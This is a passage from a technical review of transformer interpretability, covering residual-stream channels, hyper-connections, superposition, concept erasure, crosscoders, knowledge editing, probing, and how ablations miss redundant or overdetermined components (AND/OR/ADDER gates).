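Other work narrows the channels further or makes them depend on the prompt. *Beyond Components* (2025) reports that most heads in the IOI circuit are strongly active along only a few of their singular directions. According to *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), information passes between two tokens only when they activate matching directions in both the part of the head that determines where to attend and the part that moves content. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific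 Circuits in Language Models* (2026) therefore traces which earlier writes cause one head to attend from one token to another on a particular prompt. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) instead pools the heads' weights to look for directions that the whole model shares.

A nearly private channel is possible if someone builds both the writer and the reader. Oskin inserted a new writer and a new reader in different layers of a trained model and connected them through a random direction. This worked because the stream used only about 170 to 195 effective dimensions through the middle layers, excluding a few coordinates with very high variance. But the model's own layers did not divide the space into separate bands. Layers 8 to 11 together used about 183 effective dimensions, hardly more than the 175 or so used by the widest of them, whereas four separate bands of that size would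 need around 700.

Alignment thus restores part of the idea of a channel. Researchers can use it to show that a reader is sensitive to a writer's output and to predict which directions are worth removing. But they can't use it to remove the link between one writer and one reader without affecting others. Deleting a direction from the reader's weights blocks what every writer adds along it, and deleting it from the stream also affects every other reader.

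A large virtual weight between two components also doesn't guarantee that the later one receives what the earlier one wrote. Suppose A writes 3 along some direction, B reads it and writes −3 along the same direction, and C reads the total. The virtual weight from A to C is large, but C receives 0. If we remove A, B has nothing to cancel, so C still receives 0. If we remove only B, C receives 3.

We also can't tell from the weights whether a relay is needed. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that head 4.7 attends mostly to its own position, reads directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes in directions that many later heads read. It seems to pass information along within a position, but the stream already does that by itself, and they leave open how much the head adds. Because the stream carries information forward by itself, information can also bypass a patched component in an experiment.

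### Models with several streams

Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several, usually four. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) says frontier models increasingly use them. A read gate takes a weighted sum of the streams as the input to an attention or MLP layer. A write gate sets how much of the layer's output to add to each stream, and a mixing matrix can move information between streams. The model computes these weights separately for every token.

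If there is no mixing, the input to layer $j$ is

$$u_j = X_0^{\top} r_j + \sum_{k<j} (r_j\cdot s_k)\,o_k ,$$

where $X_0$ holds the starting values of the streams, $r_j$ is the layer's read gate, $s_k$ is the write gate of an earlier layer and $o_k$ is that layer's output. Zhang and colleagues use the number $r_j\cdot s_k$ to make training cheaper, but it also measures how open the channel is between two layers. In a plain residual stream, it is 1 for every pair. With two streams, a layer that reads with gate (0.1, 0.9) receives 0.28 of an output written with gate (1, 0.2) and 0.92 of one written with (0.2, 1).

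This design is closer to separate channels, with four disjoint routes at each position in the stream drawing instead of one. But four gates can't produce an arbitrary weight for every pair of layers. The gates are also always positive, so no channel closes completely. All heads in a layer share its gates, and each stream is still a sum with no record of which components wrote to it.

Mixing between the streams seems mostly unnecessary. In tests of 15-billion-parameter models, Zhang and colleagues found that a version without mixing matched the standard constrained design, averaging 55.4 on benchmarks compared with 55.0. Unconstrained mixing did slightly better, at 56.2, but it can amplify or weaken signals as they pass through many layers.

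Several groups have measured whether the streams duplicate one another. Peng and colleagues trained a model with 781 million parameters and four streams. They set two streams to zero at one layer, restored one of them, and recorded how much of the change in the model's output probabilities this undid. When they zeroed streams 0 and 2, restoring stream 0 undid 81 percent of the change and restoring stream 2 undid 75 percent, which they call functional redundancy. The result was uneven for streams 1 and 3, at 67 and 82 percent respectively, although those streams held similar representations.

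These figures are weaker evidence of redundancy than they look. If the damage from losing each stream simply added up, the two recoveries for a pair would sum to 100 percent. They sum to between 138 and 155 percent for all six pairs, which could mean that the streams overlap but could also result from how Peng and colleagues measured damage. They used the KL divergence, which for small changes grows with roughly the square of the change in the logits. If losing either of two streams moved the logits equally far in the same direction, losing both would do four times as much damage as losing one. Restoring either would then recover 75 percent, for a sum of 150 percent, even if neither could compensate for the other. The approximation is rough for large changes, but it gives almost the same numbers as the experiment.

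*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion parameters. The paper used an effective count, $1/\sum_j p_j^2$, to measure how evenly a layer uses the four streams, where $p_j$ is stream $j$'s share of the gate weights. The count is 4 if the layer uses all the streams equally and 1 if all the weight is on one stream. It averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, which might suggest that two of the four streams are spare.

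In ablations, keeping only the three largest gate weights at each layer raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 3 percent. Keeping only two raised it by 12 percent for reading and 14 percent for writing. Keeping only two write weights also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 96 to 58 percent. The least-used stream changed from layer to layer, so no single stream could be deleted throughout the model. The streams had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 after the first layer, so they were far from being copies of one another.

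Smaller models can behave differently. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that their four-stream models did most of their reading and writing through one stream. All streams start as identical copies of the embedding, so a small early advantage can grow as later layers keep writing to the same stream. Giving the streams slightly different starting values reduced the imbalance and improved perplexity.

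Training goals also affect how similar streams become. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added streams to a search model that matches documents both by exact words and by meaning. The streams stayed highly similar throughout the network when both goals used all of them, but diverged in the final layers when each goal had its own. Similarity alone doesn't show that one stream could replace another, as the lopsided pair in Peng and colleagues' experiment illustrates.

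*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) builds in more separation, with one stream for information derived from the tokens and another for information from context.

### Models that can look back at earlier layers

Attention residuals replace the running sum with a choice among earlier outputs. In the full version, as *Depth Memory* (2026) describes it, the model stores the embedding and every layer's output separately. Layer $l$ receives

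$$a_l = \sum_{i<l}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_{l,i} = 1,$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, the other $v_i$ are earlier outputs, and the model computes the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ for each token. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the earlier outputs as "individually addressable". Two writes with the same sum are no longer indistinguishable, because a later layer can weight them differently.

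Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so larger models tend to use a version that saves memory by adding up the outputs within blocks of layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an 80-billion-parameter model that uses blocks of four transformer layers. Within a block, the outputs are summed just as in an ordinary residual stream.

Here too, removing one source changes the weights of the others, because the weights have to add up to 1. If three sources have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a researcher removes the first, the others rise to 0.6 and 0.4. In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) removed sources this way from a 0.6-billion-parameter model that had to look up a value in a short list. Javadov sorted the sources into the embedding, the current block, the most recent completed block and older blocks.

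The weights were a poor guide to importance. In the MLP layers, the embedding had less than half the weight of the current block, but removing it did five times as much damage as removing the current block. The most recent completed block received about 9 percent of the weight, and removing it had almost no effect.

Javadov's results allow a rough check for redundancy, though the study was not designed to measure it. Removing the current block, the most recent completed block and the older blocks one group at a time lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 4.2, 0.1 and 1.8, or 6.1 in total. Removing all three at once lowered it by 25.0. Sources with overlapping information would produce such a gap, because those that remain can make up for the one removed. A simpler explanation is that when only the embedding is available, no layer can build on another layer's work. Javadov also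 warns that a source whose removal does nothing may still carry information that other sources can supply. Testing this for the most recent completed block would require removing it together with each of the others in turn.

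## Superposition and information spread over many directions

Components can write to a plain residual stream along far more directions than it has dimensions. GPT-2 small's 12 MLP layers contain 36,864 neurons, each with its own writing direction, and each of its 144 heads can write along another 64. That makes 46,080 writing directions for a stream of 768 dimensions, or 60 per dimension. The embeddings and the unembedding also need some of the stream's dimensions, although Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide streams they mostly use a small fraction of them.

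Sixty writers per dimension would be no problem if they all wrote about the same few things. The stream gets crowded because later components have to tell many different things apart. Researchers call these things features. There is no agreed definition, but a feature is roughly a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the last word was a name". In a linear representation, each feature $i$ has a direction $W_i$, and the whole vector is

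$$h = \sum_i x_i W_i ,$$

where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

### Three features in a plane

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn to represent features in superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) traces the idea to earlier work on embeddings and treats superposition as one kind of distributed representation, the long-standing idea that many units jointly represent an item.

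One arrangement that the toy networks learned puts three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane:

$$W_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Two features interfere if the dot product of their directions is not zero. Here it is −0.5 for every pair, so a component that reads along feature 2's direction gets −0.5 instead of 0 when only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this error.

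| Active features | Stream | Readings of 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect with one active feature, too weak with two, and useless with three. The arrangement works only if the features are rarely active together. If each of the three is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, exactly one is active in 95 percent of the cases where any are. If each is active half the time, that share falls to 43 percent.

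*Toy Models of Superposition* also defines how much of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. For the triangle this is $1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, so three features share two dimensions equally. Two features in exactly opposite directions get half a dimension each.

In experiments by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, a network was trained to compress a list of feature values into a shorter list and then reconstruct the original. Without a ReLU at the end, it stored only as many features as it had dimensions. With a ReLU, the number stored depended on how often the features were zero. A network with five features and two dimensions stored two features when they were always active, four in opposite pairs when each was zero 80 percent of the time, and all five in a pentagon when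 each was zero 90 percent of the time. Negative interference does no harm when only one feature is active, because the ReLU removes it, which helps explain why the networks learned these arrangements. The researchers cautioned that it was very unclear how far these results apply to real networks.

Later work supports the basic account of superposition. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in toy models with 1,000 features, common features tended to be better represented than rare ones, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, changed the degree of superposition.

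*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap between features can strengthen the signal when they tend to occur together, whereas the toy models mostly treated interference as noise to minimize. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, in which features overlap because they are related. In one example, the features of a hand game overlap with each other, as do those of a coin, but the two sets do not overlap. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) also argues that overlap can reflect the features' meanings instead of random packing.

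Overlap between feature directions can look like redundancy. Suppose "whiskers" and "fur" are usually active together and their directions, each of length 1, have a dot product of 0.3. A component that reads along the "whiskers" direction gets 1.3 when both are active. If we remove the "whiskers" write, it still gets 0.3, almost a quarter of the original signal, even though no other component wrote "whiskers".

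### What a second copy buys

When two components write the same feature in different directions, we can use a simple model of a crowded stream to work out how much the second copy helps. This derivation is original and not a published result.

Suppose a component writes a feature as a vector of length 1 along a direction $u$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions. At the same time, $k$ other features are active, each with length 1 and a random direction. A reader along $u$ gets a signal of 1 plus a small random contribution from every other feature. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 averages zero and has variance $1/d$, so the total noise has variance $k/d$. The signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the squared signal divided by the variance of the noise, is

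$$\frac{1^2}{k/d} = \frac{d}{k}.$$

With 768 dimensions and 48 other active features, the ratio is 16, so the signal is four times the typical size of the noise.

Now let a second component write the same feature along $u'$, which is perpendicular to $u$. A reader along $u+u'$ gets a signal of 2. Its noise has variance $2k/d$, because the reading vector is longer. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{2^2}{2k/d} = \frac{2d}{k},$$

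or 32 in the example. The first component could have achieved the same without help by writing √2 times louder along $u$, since this gives a signal of √2 and leaves the noise at $k/d$. The two cases match because $u+u'$ is itself a single vector of length √2. The stream only holds the sum, so two copies amount to one louder write in a new direction.

If every other feature has a copy too, each of them is also √2 times longer. This doubles the noise variance to $4k/d$, and the ratio returns to $4/(4k/d) = d/k$. In between, the benefit to copied features comes at the expense of the rest:

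| Share of the other active features with a copy | Ratio for a copied feature | Ratio for an uncopied feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 16 |
| Half | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| All | 16 | 8 |

Copying a feature in this model is therefore equivalent to strengthening its signal, and it uses up capacity that all features share. Layer normalization doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratios, because it scales the signal and the noise equally.

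The second copy is also a poor backup. If we remove the component that writes along $u$, a reader along $u+u'$ gets a signal of 1 but still picks up noise from both directions. The ratio falls from 32 to 8, half the 16 that a single writer with a matched reader would have.

Unlike a stronger write along direction $u$, a copy of the information along another direction $u'$ survives if something removes $u$. This suggests looking for copies by removing a direction and checking whether the information is still there.

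### Why removing directions does not count copies

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict some property, removes the classifier's direction from every vector, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on GloVe, a set of word embeddings older than the transformer. At first, a linear classifier could separate the most male-associated words from the most female-associated ones with 100 percent accuracy, but after 35 rounds accuracy had fallen to 49.3 percent. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions, which seems like a lot of redundancy.

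But Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, got the same linear protection from one projection on a task where the iterative method needed 10 to 15. They removed the direction from the average male-associated vector to the average female-associated one. The iterative method's classifiers depend mainly on the words nearest the boundary between the groups, so their directions can differ from this one. If a classifier's direction is 30 degrees off, removing it leaves half of the difference between the averages. Ten such rounds would reduce that difference to about a thousandth of its original size, but they would all be removing parts of the same difference.

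The number of copies we count can also depend on which direction we remove first. Suppose a property $s$ is either 1 or −1, component A writes $s(1, 0)$, and component B writes $s(0, 1)$. The stream then contains $s(1, 1)$. If we remove the direction (1, 0), we can still read $s$ perfectly from what B wrote, so there seem to be two copies. If we instead remove (1, 1), nothing is left, so there seems to be only one.

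*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for removing all linear information about a property while changing the vectors as little as possible. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a yes-or-no property, this formula removes at most one direction, after a rescaling that accounts for the spread of the data. This holds whether one component wrote the property or a hundred did. The number of rounds in iterative nullspace projection therefore can't be a count of independent copies.

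Linear removal also leaves other information behind. After the 35 rounds on GloVe, a small nonlinear network could still recover gender with 85 percent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a property hidden across a whole dataset may still be recoverable within part of it, for example among nurses in a dataset of many professions.

*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a vector along one direction can change the language in which a language model answers, but that removing this direction doesn't fully stop the model from using the language, especially Spanish. The paper describes the encoding as partially redundant. However, the model has more than two languages to distinguish, so one direction may never have contained all the information. Spanish could survive because the removal was incomplete, even if the model had no second copy of the information.

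### Features that persist through the layers

The stream carries earlier writes forward, so the same information can turn up at many depths. To study this, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extends the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder normally works on one layer, but a crosscoder uses one dictionary for many layers at once.

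On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder did substantially better than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features. Lindsey and colleagues take this as evidence of "redundant (linearly correlated) structure across layers". Some of this redundancy is inevitable in a residual stream. If a component writes a vector in layer 3 and nothing cancels it, the vector is still there in layer 10, so separate autoencoders trained on each layer would find that single write eight times.

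Most of the features, though, were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, and their directions drifted substantially from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues infer that the residual connections don't simply carry the features along unchanged. They also found signs that MLP layers write many features again in a different direction without changing what they represent.

A crosscoder can make a feature look more spread out than it is. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight layers of several models and compared two measures of spread. Both have the form

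$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell S_\ell}{\max_\ell S_\ell},$$

which is 1 if everything depends on one layer and 8 if all layers matter equally. In the first measure, $S_\ell$ is the size of the weights that the crosscoder uses to rebuild layer $\ell$. In the second, it is how much the feature's activation changes when layer $\ell$ is missing from the crosscoder's input. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the average was above 7 for weights but only about 2 for dependence.

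This gap could appear even if the information is in more than two layers. If eight layers contain the same persistent write, a crosscoder can take it from any one of them and ignore the rest. Demou and colleagues made the layers share parameters, and hid random layers during training to discourage reliance on one layer. The average dependence roughly doubled. Both numbers describe how the crosscoder uses the layers, and the transformer itself may use them differently.

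### Facts that can be edited elsewhere

Edits to a model's weights raise the same problem. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (*Does Localization Inform Editing?*, 2023) tested whether the best layer for changing a fact is the layer that seems to store it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

To locate a fact, they used causal tracing. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", which should continue with "Seattle", this method adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original outputs of a few neighboring MLP layers and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back. To change the fact, they mostly used ROME, which alters the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a chosen false answer.

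Hase and colleagues found that ROME achieved on average more than 96 percent of the greatest possible increase in the false answer's probability at every layer they tested except the last. Causal tracing placed many facts outside the layers that editors usually choose. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. When the researchers tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent.

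They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They also give a reason to doubt this. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the stream.

Another possible explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that the edit succeeds because of its size. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so every later layer receives the vector that an edited layer writes. If this vector is large enough, it can outweigh what the other layers contribute, and no layer would need to hold a spare copy of the original fact. The experiments do show that being able to change an answer by editing a layer is poor evidence that the answer came from that layer.

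### Present, read and needed

Many of these disputes come from confusing three claims. Information is present at some point in a model if a probe, usually a simple classifier or regression trained on the activations, can recover it there. It is read if changing it changes what a later component computes. It is needed if removing it makes the output worse while the rest of the model runs as usual. Needed information must be read, and read information must be present in some form, though perhaps not one that a linear probe can detect. But information can be present without being read, and read without being needed.

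The residual stream keeps most of what components add, so the presence of information there is only weak evidence that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that when a model is shown an image, its residual stream contains information about nearly everything in the scene, including background objects not mentioned in the question. In *Representation Without Control* (2026), a probe could distinguish final financial losses from paper losses using a Gemma model's residual stream, but pushing the stream along the relevant direction failed to control the model's answers.

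Probes can miss information that affects a model's answer and find information that doesn't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, probes found little information about the count at the image positions containing objects, but swapping in activations from another image at those positions changed the answer. In the last layer, a probe could recover the count from those positions, but swapping the activations no longer affected the answer.

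*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes an experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B in which a probe had to tell two kinds of task apart. This was easy because the prompts used different words, and a single random direction was enough for 82.5 percent accuracy on average. The direction with a very strong effect on the model's behavior gave only 54 percent, barely better than guessing. Counting the directions from which a probe can read the task would therefore turn up an almost unlimited number of apparent copies, and would probably miss the direction that strongly affects behavior.

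In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) tested all three claims in one model, AION-1, a transformer trained on astronomical data. They used it to predict redshift, a proxy for a galaxy's distance, from brightness measurements and an image. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The intact model scored 0.931. When they replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the score fell to 0.556, which is more evidence that the model uses how spread out a galaxy looks.

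In the first layer, which has 12 heads, a probe on head 1 predicted a galaxy's spatial extent with an $R^2$ of 0.767, compared with 0.643 for the next-best head. Yet setting head 1's output to zero changed the redshift score by less than 0.002 for both compact and extended galaxies. A probe on the other 11 heads together reached an $R^2$ of 0.771. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across heads.

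Another of their results makes this less clear. When they replaced the outputs of every head in the layer except head 3 with averages at once, the redshift score only fell to 0.928. Backup from the ten other heads in that group therefore can't be the only reason head 1 was dispensable, because their outputs were replaced too. Head 3 may have carried enough information by itself, although it was the worst of the 12 for reading out spatial extent. Later layers may also have recomputed the information from the image.

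Removing head 3 lowered the model's score by 0.052, compared with 0.003 for the next most important head in the layer. For the dustiest fifth of galaxies, removing head 3 lowered the score by 0.108. But a linear probe on the head's output recovered the amount of dust only weakly, with an $R^2$ of 0.264, and none of the astronomical calculations that Zhang and colleagues tested explains what the head does.

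They also used LEACE to erase spatial extent from the first layer's output. The probe's score dropped from 0.903 to 0, then returned to 0.909 right after the next layer's attention step, close to the 0.912 in the intact model. That attention step could have rebuilt the information from individual positions, because the probe used the average over all positions in the input and the erasure didn't have to remove everything each position contained. The recovery is therefore not clear evidence of a backup copy. The recovered information was also less useful to the rest of the model, even though the probe read it about as well as before. At the end of the network, a probe for redshift scored 0.865 instead of 0.918, a loss about five times as large as the one from a control erasure.

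### Writes that are no longer needed

A component may also need a write at one layer that nothing needs afterwards. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) tested this in small two-layer transformers that sort lists. After the first MLP had read the first attention layer's output, the experimenters could usually delete that output from the stream, and the model still sorted correctly. The MLP's own write contained everything that later steps needed. They could usually delete the MLP's write too before the final readout, but the exceptions included five models in which it still carried information found nowhere else.

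Ordinary ablation would give a different result for the first attention layer, because it removes the layer's output before it reaches the MLP. The layer may be essential even though its direct contribution to the final sum is redundant.

A write can also be useful even if no layer reads it for a while. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a model with two residual streams, one of which keeps information from the early layers. The middle layers hardly read from or write to that stream, but it becomes active again near the end.

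In a crowded stream, it would make sense to clear away old writes. Elhage and colleagues called this memory management when they saw hints of it in 2021. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, then measured it in a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional stream. They tracked how much of a component's write $b$ was still present in the stream $a$ using

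$$\mathrm{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2},$$

which is 1 if the write is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For one head in the first layer, the value stayed near 1 through the second layer and then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of the third. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91 percent of the early head's output.

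To check that these six heads were responding to the early head's write, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from the input that determines what they copy. The heads then mostly stopped canceling the write, and 91 percent of it remained after the layer. Ablating the early head would therefore also stop most of the later erasure, which is one way the total effect can be smaller than the direct effect.

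Erasure can make a direct effect misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicted "bottom", and the early head's write appeared to favor "bottom" over "top". But the head favored "bottom" just as much when researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, so it was not using the prompt to find the answer. Across ordinary text, the later heads canceled on average about 61 percent of the early head's apparent contribution to the choice between the two most likely tokens.

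Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, but there are signs of something similar in the neurons of larger models. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the reading and writing directions of neurons in 12 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In the early and middle layers, neurons tended to add more of what they detected, while in later layers they tended more towards subtracting it. Because the comparison uses only the weights, it shows which neurons are set up to cancel a direction, but not which components' writes they cancel or how much of those writes remains.

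When a later component erases a write, a probe's result depends heavily on where we place the probe. In the four-layer model, nearly all of the early head's write would still be present after the second layer, but very little would remain after the third layer's attention. Probing at either point wouldn't show whether a component in the second layer had already read the write and stored its own result in another direction. To find out whether the model needs a write, we have to remove it before anything reads it and also stop other components from supplying the same information.

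## Components that can be removed singly but not together

Removing one component and checking whether the answer changes is a version of the but-for test. Courts use this test to decide whether a defendant's act caused harm, by considering whether the victim would have been harmed but for that act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in tort and criminal law. David Lewis built a philosophical theory on the same idea in 1973. According to the encyclopedia's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held that one actual event causally depends on another if the first would not have occurred without the second.

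### Two ways the test fails

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest at the same moment as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned the forest down. By the but-for test, neither caused the fire, because the forest would still have burned if only one had been absent.

The other failure is preemption. Two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. B sees A pull the trigger and doesn't fire. A's shot kills the dictator, but if A had held back, B would have fired, so the death didn't depend on A either. In the forest, both causes run their full course, whereas here one cause stops the other.

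Courts don't follow their own test in these cases. When either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm, they hold each culpable person liable. When one act preempts another, they hold only the person who did the preempting act liable. They also impose liability when three factors are present and any two would have been enough, which is the same structure as the three flight-control computers that vote.

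*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) repairs the test in two ways. A cause can be a set of events, provided no smaller set qualifies, and one may hold other variables at their actual values while removing the cause. In the forest, the lightning and the match together are a cause, and each is only part of it. If the fire had needed both, each would be a cause by itself. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) measures this with a responsibility score, which is one divided by the number of variables that have to be changed or held fixed. The lightning scores 1/2 when either source is enough and 1 when the fire needs both.

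Freezing solves preemption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Halpern adds a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the intact bottle. If we freeze this variable at its actual value, "no", and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. No choice of frozen variables makes the bottle survive when we remove Billy's throw instead. Freezing doesn't help with the forest fire, because the match was actually burning and freezing it keeps it burning.

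In a freezing test, a researcher ablates one transformer component while holding a second at the output it had in the intact model. If the second is a dormant backup, which contributes little until the first is removed, holding it at that low output shows what the first contributed. If both were already active, the test shows no more than an ordinary ablation, and the researcher has to remove both.

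Mueller (2024) applied this literature to neural networks in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suppose neurons A₁ and A₂ can each raise a later neuron almost to its maximum. Ablating either one then barely changes the later neuron, so a researcher who tests components one at a time would discard both. Mueller classed the backup heads of the IOI circuit as preemption, but noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of one effect usually add up in these networks, so each makes a measurable difference.

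Graded effects only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.5 and two components contribute 0.4 each, the search drops both, even though together they contribute 0.8. Testing combinations would avoid this, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 triples. Mueller points out that preemption is easier to search for, because researchers can ablate the components they have already found and look for others that start to matter.

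### Three gates from one sum

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these cases as logic gates. A gate consists of a receiving component and the components that send to it. In an AND gate the receiver needs all of its senders, in an OR gate any one of them is enough, and in an ADDER gate each sender contributes its own share.

They illustrate this with a one-layer transformer whose stream has a single dimension. Two heads each write a constant, and a later unit applies a function to their sum, $x$. Both heads write 1, except in the ADDER case, where the second writes 1.5.

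| Gate | Function of the sum | Both heads | First only | Second only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The heads write the same numbers in the AND and OR rows, so the difference is in the unit that reads them, as with the on-off units of a feedforward network. In a real transformer, the same two heads could form an OR gate for one reader and an AND gate for another on the same prompt.

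### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Researchers can test a component by noising or denoising. Both methods need a clean prompt, such as the sentence about Mary and John, and a corrupted version, for example with the second "John" replaced by "Alice". In noising, researchers run the clean prompt and replace one component's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. In denoising, they run the corrupted prompt and insert one component's clean output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behavior, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it.

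Chen and colleagues' toy model makes the difference easy to follow, with zero as the corrupted value:

| Gate | Corrupt one head in the clean run | Restore one head in the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Output falls from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| OR | Output stays at 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 |
| ADDER | Output falls from 2.5 to 1.5 or 1 | Output rises from 0 to 1 or 1.5 |

Noising reveals both heads of the AND gate and neither head of the OR gate. Denoising does the reverse. Either method reveals both heads of the ADDER gate.

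Most automated methods for finding circuits use noising, but they don't all fail on OR gates in the same way. ACDC is a greedy search that goes through the connections in order and leaves out each one whose removal does little harm. Removing the first head of the OR gate changes nothing, so ACDC leaves it out. Removing the second head then destroys the output, so ACDC keeps it. In the opposite order, it would keep the first head instead. EAP, which estimates effects from gradients, misses both heads because the OR function has zero slope at $x = 2$, which makes each head's estimated effect zero. At $x = 0$, where denoising starts, the slope is 1 and EAP finds both.

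An incomplete circuit can still reproduce the model's behavior. Chen and colleagues give the example of a receiver that adds the outputs of an AND gate, which needs both A₁ and A₂, and an OR gate, which needs either A₃ or A₄. The smallest circuit that reproduces the full output contains A₁, A₂ and one of the two OR senders. But deleting that circuit from the model leaves the other OR sender working. Destroying the output requires deleting A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂. A researcher who looks for the smallest set that reproduces the output will therefore find a different circuit from one who looks for the smallest set whose removal destroys it.

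Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising on GPT-2 small. They labeled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. Repeated searches agreed with each other more when they used the combined method. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, two runs of EdgePruning differed on average by about 90 more connections with noising alone than with the combined method.

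In the IOI circuit, the OR gates almost always joined senders with the same function. For example, several induction heads fed an S-inhibition head through an OR gate, as did several S-inhibition heads feeding a backup name mover. The AND gates joined senders with different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that feed an induction head. The three name movers formed an ADDER gate at the output, as expected for heads whose logits sum. Overall, ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

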